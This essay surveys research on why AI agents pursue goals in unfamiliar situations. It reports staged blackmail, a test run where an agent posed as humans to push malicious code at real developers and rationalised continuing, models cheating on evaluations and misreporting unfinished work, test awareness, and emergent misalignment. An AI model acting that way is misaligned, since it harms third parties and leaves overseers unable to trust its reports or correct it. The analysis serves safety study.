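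The agents' preferences also depended on their whole training history. After training on a different second goal, agents still had some preference for features of the first. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. Brown and Young fitted a simple model of this process only to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version of the model that ignored it did almost as well.

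Shape usually influenced these agents more than color, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found, so neither result is a general rule about what networks learn. The study also used one kind of network and one random seed per training sequence, which is a real limitation given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. Choosing consistently between two visible objects is also much easier than carrying out a long plan.

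Evidence from language models is more limited. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied agents that learned by reinforcement learning to call tools such as a search engine. During training, a superficial cue in the prompt, such as a formatting tag, tended to appear with tasks that needed a certain tool. The researchers then put the cue in prompts where that tool was useless. Search cues increased search calls on mathematics problems by up to 39.2%. Code cues had been just as strongly correlated with their tool but had no similar effect, because the agent had learned to do the search task but not the code task.

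This matches Langosco and colleagues' first condition, that an agent must acquire a skill before it can misapply it, so a more competent agent may be misled by more shortcuts. But searching in response to a tag is much closer to a reflex than to pursuing a goal, and the experiment doesn't show the agent working around an obstacle to complete its search. An additional reward also suppressed the unnecessary calls without making the agent less accurate.

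### One broken correlation

In the clearest of these experiments, the researchers broke one correlation and changed nothing else. In one, they moved the coin but kept the controls, enemies and gravity the same. In another, the misleading partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, but the agent could still see and avoid the obstacles. The agents' skills carried over because nothing those skills depended on had changed.

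Skills can fail when a change affects what they depend on. The agent that had capably followed its partner got stuck when its view was upside down. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents became much slower at reaching either object when the line was blue, a color that isn't used to make yellow on a screen. A change can also leave an agent with both a wrong goal and too little skill to pursue it.

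The contractor's notice in the office agent's inbox is the same kind of case as the moved coin. The only change is that an order no longer means the sender had the right to give it, so the agent still has the skills to pursue whatever goal it has learned.

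## Harmful actions by language-model agents in unusual situations

The goals of a language-model agent are harder to trace than those of an agent in a coin-moving game experiment, where researchers know exactly what they rewarded. They could come from the agent's prompt, from anything that post-training rewarded, or from its pretraining text. To judge whether a harmful action was part of pursuing a goal, it helps to check whether the agent does the same again in the same situation, whether it tries another route when something blocks the first, and whether its actions serve an identifiable outcome. An agent that blundered will usually fail at least one of these tests.

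### Blackmail in staged dilemmas

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had models act as autonomous agents in fictional workplaces and put obstacles in the way of their goals. According to passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer the researchers tested showed at least some willingness to do serious harm, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. The researchers attributed the behavior to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion.

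Blackmail is evidence of some planning within a run, because the scenarios let a model act against an impending event, and a threat makes sense only as a way to prevent that event. But "at least some willingness" is a weak standard, since a model can meet it by misbehaving once in many attempts.

A common objection to these tests is that the scenario itself suggests the misconduct. Pretraining trains a model to continue text in the expected way, and when a prompt introduces a looming danger and a convenient way to stop it, a reader of thrillers would expect blackmail next. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues support this to some extent, since adding stories about well-behaved AIs to the training made misconduct in such tests less frequent. The behavior would still be dangerous under this explanation, because an agent with a real email account that acts out a story still sends the threat.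 The objection does undermine estimates of how often this would happen in practice, because real offices seldom present a danger together with a convenient way to stop it.

Lynch and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no such case in real deployments. An opportunity to do harm doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make models act harmfully. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked for sabotage of research by four leading models and confirmed no instances.

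### An attack on real people

The most serious case of 2026 also came from a test. In July, UK AISI asked several models to break into a small simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in 10 of which an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

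In the worst run, the testers' instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route, which made the task very difficult and perhaps impossible. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's findings. Mythos 5 first tried approaches within the rules and failed. It then concluded that the test network would download software from a public code repository, which belonged to developers unconnected with the test. Posing as a human, it submitted malicious code to them. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model invented another person to vouch for it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer found problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. The maintainers never accepted the code, and the run ended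 only because the model had used up its text budget. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that no real-world harm resulted.

This run is strong evidence of recovery from obstacles, since the model tried again to do the same thing after each setback. Its goal is also easy to identify, because it was trying to get the data that its instructions told it to get. Yet the plan probably couldn't have worked, since the repository had no known connection to the test network. An agent can therefore pursue a goal persistently and resourcefully while being badly wrong about a basic fact. That error made the incident resemble an industrial accident, although the hot mess theory would not predict such persistence.

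Mythos 5 used different means in the other eight runs in which it overstepped. XenoSpectrum reports that the model repeatedly guessed at a password in six of them and tried to manipulate AI code reviewers in five. The model would look erratic if we compared these runs by its actions, but not if we compared them by what the actions were for.

The situation has something in common with the moved coin. In most exercises, everything within reach presumably belongs to the exercise, so an agent loses nothing by treating whatever it finds as a target. Here, not everything within reach belonged to the exercise, but the agent's hacking skills worked as well as before. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require details of Mythos 5's training that AISI did not have.

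### Replaying the incident

Anthropic replayed the worst run many times without real internet access. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started early in the run. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays. Editing the record to show that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5%.

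Anthropic suggests that the model had a kind of momentum, which fits the goal-drift experiments, where agents tended to continue whatever behavior their history showed. Momentum also casts doubt on the calculation about rare triggers, because an aim that is fairly easy to prevent at the start may be very likely to survive each later step.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested how much evidence it would take to stop the model. They resumed the task just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements to the summary of its earlier work. The statements indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Another AI simulated everything that followed, so the model could not affect anyone.

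With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as completed acts. If its true rate of continuing were below 88%, the chance of this result would be less than 5%. Adding a section that told it not to attack worked much better, but it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

Information about real people nearly always prevented the attack in Anthropic's investigation but made no difference in AISI's. Timing probably explains part of this difference. Anthropic's successful edit came before the attack began, whereas AISI's came when the malicious code was ready to send. Anthropic's edit also put a thought about harm into the model's own reasoning, while AISI's supplied facts from which the model still had to infer the harm. Models often didn't write down that inference. Only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the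 model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

The condensed summary may also have contributed to the original incident. It referred to real people as "personas", which would have reinforced the model's mistake each time it read its own history. That wording can't explain AISI's results, because the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones before their experiments. They also noticed that models which didn't continue the attack typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

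### What the model did and what it said

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, in August, AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. To find out more, Järviniemi and colleagues interrupted the replays and asked Mythos 5 directly. After they added about four statements to the summary, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they let it continue the task instead, it attacked as often as before.

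Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap just for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

These models may not be harming people knowingly, because the question may have made a model consider something it would otherwise have ignored. A driver who is late for a meeting might speed past a school without thinking about it, yet still give the right answer if asked about speeding near schools. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalized less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Good behavior did carry over from advising to acting in the experiments by Kutasov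 and colleagues, but developers evidently can't count on this.

Mythos 5's mistakes all favored continuing, so thoughtlessness doesn't fully explain its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the repository contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Another, in 34%, was that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Some answers treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Mythos 5 came out in June 2026.

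All of these arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion would probably have also produced some mistaken arguments that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments for simulation than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. In runs with all 16 statements in place, it said more and more often as the task went on that the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence didn't support this.

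Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favored models whose reasoning reached whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but describe their evidence as indirect. If they are right, the bias would consistently favor finishing whatever task the model had, rather than any particular outcome in the world. The agents in Lv and colleagues' experiment that made up answers when their tools failed may have had a milder form of the same problem.

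This kind of reasoning makes harmful behavior harder to catch. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed a separate incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning justified what it did.

### Newer models and suspicion of tests

AISI's researchers created 100 varied cybersecurity challenges in simulation to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each challenge named a permitted target and started at a point where several attempts had already failed. The researchers measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

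| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
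| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The incident was not a fluke. A model's reasons for not attacking matter as much as how often it attacks, because a model that holds back only when an attack looks too difficult may attack more often as it becomes more capable. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since most of its runs reached its memory limit before they were due to end.

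Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with capability. Among Anthropic's, it rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell sharply in later models. Anthropic's replays of the original incident showed a similar improvement, with newer models beginning the attack at most 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum points out that the two organizations differ on the reason. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test.

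A model's suspicions can distort these results in either direction. If it believes its targets are simulated, it may attack more freely than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32% is hard to interpret, even though its attacks also broke the rules of the simulated task. A model may also behave better than usual if it believes somebody is checking its conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being checked in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

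Suspicion of tests is also becoming more common elsewhere. In Anthropic's audits, the share of transcripts in which internal signs of test awareness were linked to one of the model's choices was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that reports these figures, criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what a model does.

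A rough calculation suggests that test awareness could account for the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.1 recognized practically every scenario as a test, including those where it didn't mention this. Suppose that it never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of runs, its overall rate is 0.6 × (1 − *a*). For this to equal 0.3%, *a* must be 99.5%. Such a high share is possible, because the scenarios resembled one another and an AI simulated them all, but it seems more likely that the training also helped.

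Developers also should not ignore misconduct because a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said this while it was attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. An agent can create an unusual situation for itself by wrongly believing that it is in a simulation.

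### Cheating and the appearance of success

Far more ordinary misconduct also has a consistent direction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that UK AISI gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. AISI reports in *Updates on AISI's work* that it found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol was consistent with these findings.

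In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher describes a less dramatic version of the problem. The models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often left large tasks unfinished and claimed to have completed them. They tended to skip difficult parts whose omission would be hard to notice. Their final messages contained long lists of what they had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down what was missing. When a separate AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the models often excused it as future work or blamed nonexistent time limits, and the reviewer often accepted these excuses.

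The researcher calls this "apparent-success-seeking". It passes the three tests fairly well: the behavior recurred in many projects, the models found ways around instructions intended to prevent it, and most of it made the work look better than it was. But the researcher doubts that a single goal lies behind it, and attributes much of it to a jumble of motivations that did well in training, combined with motivated reasoning. The researcher sees no sign of intentional sabotage, and suspects the behavior arose because graders rewarded work that looked finished when they couldn't easily check whether it was. This would be what Hägele and colleagues call bias_spec, the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted.

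An agent with a single goal should behave differently from one with a mixture of motives when those motives conflict. An agent that consistently aimed to look successful would do extra work whenever that made a better impression, and would deny cutting corners if it could do so without being caught. The models in the Redwood post didn't do this reliably. They typically admitted at once that they hadn't followed all the instructions when the researcher asked. They also tended to wrap up as they neared their memory limit, which could be a habit from training in which running out of space meant failure. The models that denied cheating in AISI's tests fit the single-goal explanation better, although a denial can also be a habit.

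The Redwood post is one researcher's account, informed by conversations with others, and the researcher acknowledges that it is sometimes unclear whether a failure reflects bad motives or a lack of ability. The researcher used the models for unusually difficult and hard-to-check work, which they describe as somewhat out of distribution. This makes the account less informative about typical use but more relevant to unfamiliar situations. The researcher saw about a 70% chance that this behavior would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar problems to persist in work that even experts find hard to judge.

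A mixture of motives may still be unsafe. The post warns that later models could learn to pursue apparent success that is broader and lasts longer, for example by tampering with evidence people would use to judge the results much later. That would require far more coherence than these models showed.

### How much a few cases can show

It is easy to read too much into accounts of AI misconduct, because people publish the most striking transcripts and readers naturally fill in a motive. Bot Mutiny mentions another case in which, during a test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip could serve several aims, but a single act is weak evidence for any of them without repeated runs or an obstacle the model had to get around.

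Counting ordinary runs helps to correct for this. After four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests from one supplier, where Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access but was actually online. The search relied on Claude to review suspicious transcripts and may have missed some incidents. An earlier search had missed one of the four.

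Four cases in 481 million is a tiny fraction, but most of those transcripts never gave a model a comparable opportunity. In replays of the AISI incident, which did provide one, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. Because the behavior was common in a situation that rarely arose, an average over ordinary use would make it look like occasional random lapses.

All the evidence about attacks comes from cybersecurity challenges, where hacking is the assigned task and simulated targets are normal. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how far their findings extend to other work. An agent that oversteps in a hacking challenge may be much more careful when handling a firm's invoices.

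### Where the goals came from

In the AISI incident, the prompt supplied the goal. Mythos 5 sought only access to the data from the maintainer, and it would presumably have left the repository alone if its task had been to write documentation. Similarly, the Claude agents that formed price-fixing cartels in simulated businesses had been instructed to make money. In such cases the agent pursues its assigned goal but ignores the limits on how to reach it. Clearer instructions help, as the explicit order not to attack did in most runs, but whoever writes them has to foresee which limits an agent will ignore.

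The agent's disregard for those limits most likely comes from training, since the prompt doesn't explain it. Across many tasks, the models cheated on tests, exaggerated their progress and found bad arguments for continuing, though nobody asked them to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise cites motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as causes. These tendencies probably helped models succeed in training, where giving up or reporting failure would often have lowered their scores. They can combine with any goal in a prompt, so they could make an agent dangerous even if it has no lasting aim of its own.

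The evidence is weakest for goals that come from neither rewards nor prompts. The blackmail tests are the best candidate for an example of such goals. Rewards probably didn't teach the models to blackmail, since Kutasov and colleagues saw the behavior become rarer during reinforcement learning. The prompts gave the models goals and obstacles, which explains part of the behavior, but not why a model would choose blackmail over a polite objection. Emergent misalignment, in which models become broadly malicious after training on a few bad examples, is similarly hard to explain. In both cases, a character that the model learned from text may explain the rest of the behavior.

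## Learned characters as a source of coherent behavior

A language model may act coherently in an unfamiliar situation because it is enacting a character, even if it has no lasting goal of its own. The novels, film scripts and forum arguments in its pretraining data are full of people pursuing goals, and a model that can write what these people say next can also write an agent's next action. When its training as an assistant gives no guidance, the model may do what one of these characters would do. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that this was why Claude 4 chose blackmail. Such behavior would be coherent, but it would not be a sign that training had rewarded a wrong goal.

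### From predicting text to playing a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, gives the fullest account of this idea and credits earlier writers with its main points. Its account begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose a story mentions that Linda wants David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants himself. To predict what David writes, the model needs some representation of what he wants and what Linda doesn't know. A model trained on enough text therefore learns to imitate a wide range of people, fictional characters and AIs, which the paper calls personas.

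A pretrained model can already serve as a crude assistant, because the most likely continuation of a conversation with a helpful assistant is a helpful reply. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model plays this character, "the Assistant", by default. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly selects and refines a persona the model could already imitate. The post *LLMs roleplay characters* adds that most developers specified only how the Assistant should behave (cheerful, truthful, never embarrassing to the company) and left the model to infer what kind of person behaves that way.

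The model fills gaps in its learned character with human traits. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of this account, describes how Claude once promised to deliver snacks to Anthropic's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Training seems unlikely to have rewarded that promise.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models internally represent the Assistant. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded its average internal activity in each. This activity varied most in how closely it resembled that of the default Assistant. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from the Assistant, the model more readily claimed to be someone else, with a human name and birthplace. When they pushed two pretrained models with no assistant training toward the Assistant along the same direction,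 those models more often described themselves in roles such as therapist or consultant. The Assistant therefore seems to have developed from helpful human characters.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of training can change this character. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code. The models then also praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives their rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

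According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in two controls, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The educational version contained nearly the same code, so the difference must lie in what the code implied about its author. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that someone who slips flaws into a customer's program is more likely to be malicious in general, whereas someone who supplies them for a class is just being helpful.

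The misaligned models were very inconsistent. Even on the selected questions, about four in five answers were not misaligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) measured the inconsistency by having four models play 100 people and rate moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Its ratings of the same statement, as the same person, differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with 2 after training on secure code and none before fine-tuning. None of the four models became detectably worse at general-knowledge questions.

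Much of the instability came from fine-tuning itself. Measured repeatability fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Secure code mostly moved a rating by one point, while insecure code more often changed it substantially.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as a coherent and persistent change of disposition, not a set of isolated errors. Random damage would not make a model's answers malicious on so many unrelated subjects. But chance largely determines whether any one answer is malicious, so the model would look erratic if judged only by how much its answers vary between runs. Each malicious answer is still consistent with a malicious character.

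### Characters inside the network

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each active only occasionally. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most in misaligned copies of the model, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time to see which changed the model's behavior.

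The most powerful feature, labeled "toxic persona", responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Several of the other powerful features were related to sarcasm. Different kinds of bad training data activated different mixtures of features and led to different kinds of misconduct, so the models had not all learned the same character.

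Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so the researchers suspect that training drew on something the model had already learned to represent.

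Persona vectors are a simpler tool, which another team, Chen and colleagues, introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the calculation as a difference between two averages:

v = (average activity when the model shows a trait) − (average activity when it does not).

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Marks and colleagues report that this worked for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. The same vectors also tracked changes in character caused by either prompts or further training. This is good evidence for the persona account, which treats prompting and further training as ways of selecting a character.

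The main rival explanation, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues for, is that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues found evidence against this as a full explanation. They gave the same bad training to a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had much less safety training to lose.

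But some of the misalignment caused by fine-tuning probably has nothing to do with character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some, and a good chemistry answer is little evidence that its author is malicious.

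Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in four open models. Fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. This may be because a model treats a bad answer in a chat as evidence about the Assistant, but treats a document about a villain as evidence about the villain.

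### Why the broad change is easier to learn

It seems odd that a model would become generally malicious when it could fit the training data by changing only the code it writes. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who leads the group behind much of this research, suggested that writing bad code and changing nothing else requires a very strange character, one who sabotages Python programs but is otherwise kind and honest. Pretraining text contains few people like that and many who are bad in several ways.

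Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose a model assigns the Assistant a 99% probability of being helpful, 0.9% of being malicious in everything, and 0.1% of being malicious only in code. The helpful character would write an insecure program 1% of the time, and either malicious character would do so 50% of the time.

| Insecure examples | Helpful | Malicious in everything | Malicious only in code |
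|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 66% | 30% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 87% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 90% | 10% |

Both malicious characters are equally likely to write the bad code, so the broad one stays nine times as likely as the narrow one. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, the helpful character is as likely to supply it as the malicious ones, so the probabilities don't change. This matches the result of the educational control.

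Adding examples of good behavior on other subjects changes which character the model is likely to learn. If the broadly malicious character would behave well in only half of these examples and the narrow one in 99%, five of them make the narrow character more than three times as likely as the broad one. Evans's team saw something similar when they trained a model on recipes that were harmful only if they contained seafood. When asked how to make money quickly, the model gave normal advice, but if the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships. A safety test that never mentioned the sea would have missed this behavior.

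Real training only loosely resembles Bayes' rule, and Marks and colleagues think a literal version of the comparison is too strong. But there is direct evidence that the broad change is easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that found the broad change more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a broadly misaligned solution also achieved lower loss on the narrow training task. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, and none produced a model that learned the advice as well while behaving much better elsewhere.

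The training method may matter, though. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tested low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts changes to a small number of independent directions in the weights. When the researchers raised that number from 1 to 64 in a 32-billion-parameter model, the share of its coherent prose answers that were misaligned fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. With more freedom to change, this model apparently learned the narrow lesson. Smaller models did not show this pattern.

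Nadaf tested whether the broad change relies on something already in the model before fine-tuning. He had a 14-billion-parameter model process the same text after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's activity between the two prompts pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

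This is strong evidence that the directions matter in this model, but blocking them also stopped it from learning the narrow behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that developers can remove the broad change and keep the narrow one. Nadaf started from a model that had already been post-trained, so he couldn't show that the directions came from pretraining. The educational control also failed, because this model gave misaligned answers at least as often after training on the educational code as after training on the ordinary insecure code.

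*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) investigates where such behavior comes from by controlling the pretraining data. On tasks that were harder to learn, bad behavior spread to other subjects only if the pretraining data contained enough of it. This fits the idea that fine-tuning draws on characters the model has already learned, although the tasks were artificial and much simpler than ordinary language.

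### Story-like input and alien input

If the persona account is right, a model's behavior in a situation that post-training didn't cover should depend on whether the situation resembles anything in pretraining. The model should act like a recognizable character if the situation reads like a familiar story, and the character should break down if the input is unlike any story.

Marks and colleagues describe examples of both coherent goal pursuit and erratic failure. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips and planned how to conceal it. Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Because the remark strongly suggested a villain, the example shows where the model got the idea but not how often it would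 do this unprompted. Other situations produce erratic behavior. An assistant that has to repeat one word many times can lapse into text resembling its pretraining data. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it replied with the rest of a computer program. Such replies are well-formed text, but they don't serve any goal. The RLHF Book describes a related discovery from 2023, when rare fragments of text called "glitch tokens" were found to make chatbots behave bizarrely.

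Very unfamiliar input can sometimes lead to coherent misconduct. Researchers have searched for and found gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests, even though gibberish wouldn't persuade any ordinary character. Marks and colleagues compare the effect to getting a story's author drunk. The string makes the reply begin with something like "Sure", and the model then continues as a character who has agreed to help.

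Less extreme conversations can also weaken the Assistant. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations on four subjects and found that models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing, but moved away from it when a user was distressed or asked probing questions about the models' own nature. In a separate test, the further a role had moved a model from the Assistant, the more likely the model was to answer a harmful question afterwards (r = 0.39 to 0.52). The role itself also mattered, since a demon did more harm than an angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

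Like the utility functions that fit any behavior, this account can usually be made to fit whatever a model did, because fiction contains so many characters. The office agent could be described as playing a dutiful clerk if it obeys the contractor's notice, or a careful clerk if it reports the notice. A fair test has to name the character in advance. Evans's team did this by training a model on 90 harmless facts, such as a favorite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The training data contained nothing about politics, but the model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views.

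### Whether a character can carry out a long plan

A character that emerges during a conversation may not last long. Lu and colleagues found that how close a model was to its Assistant character depended mainly on the user's latest message, not on its earlier position. A villain that appears during a conversation about AI consciousness might therefore disappear when the user asks for help with a spreadsheet.

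Agents may be different, because most of what they read is a record of their own actions. Marks and colleagues note that a model that starts its reply by agreeing to a harmful request tends to go on helping. A similar effect may have kept Claude Mythos 5 going once its attack had begun. A character learned in fine-tuning is even more durable, because it is stored in the weights and can reappear at the start of every run and in every copy.

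Evans gave Qureshi the best example of such a character at work. Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became more broadly misaligned. When researchers then used it for safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. This sabotage takes more planning than a malicious answer in a chat. But Evans also thinks current models are not very strategic or consistent, and the instability that Costa and Vicente measured would make a long plan harder.

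Models probably learn motives from stories better than they learn methods. A novel can cover ten years of plotting in a chapter and leave out nearly all the work, so a model is unlikely to learn from it how to keep a project going for two weeks. Agents learn more of that skill from reinforcement learning on long tasks. A model that combined a motive from fiction with working habits from agent training would be more dangerous.

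### What heavy reinforcement learning might change

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without characters. Marks and colleagues cite networks that learned chess and Go without human games to imitate. They expect post-training to reuse personas because that is easier than building a new kind of agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb into wings and flippers. They concede that this may change as post-training grows or moves to tasks unlike anything people do, such as running factories from raw sensor data.

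The evidence so far is mixed. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% of a post-trained model's features were new. In another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire new skills. Marks and colleagues did not notice the account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training expanded greatly, though this is only their impression.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the account for today's models but doubts that it will hold for superintelligent ones. Pretraining text contains no real superintelligence, so training has to extend the character beyond any example in the text. The post predicts that the result will differ from what a good person would become with the same abilities, because people don't develop their values by solving programming problems for reward. A reader replied that a model's existing motives would probably persist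 as it improved, because nothing requires it to start again as a new character at some level of ability. The reader also worried that a model might learn to hide resentment and act on it once it was powerful enough.

Evans thinks most sophisticated agency in current models works through personas, but that reward hacking may be an exception, coming from a drive for reward that is not fully part of the Assistant. The bad arguments Mythos 5 gave for continuing its attack fit this suggestion fairly well, since they served the task and don't obviously sound like any stock villain.

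### Whether an enacted goal is less dangerous

People often draw a language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a smiling mask. In this picture, the model has alien goals and only plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues contrast this with the view that the model is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that training the Assistant to behave well is not enough if the shoggoth view is closer to the truth.

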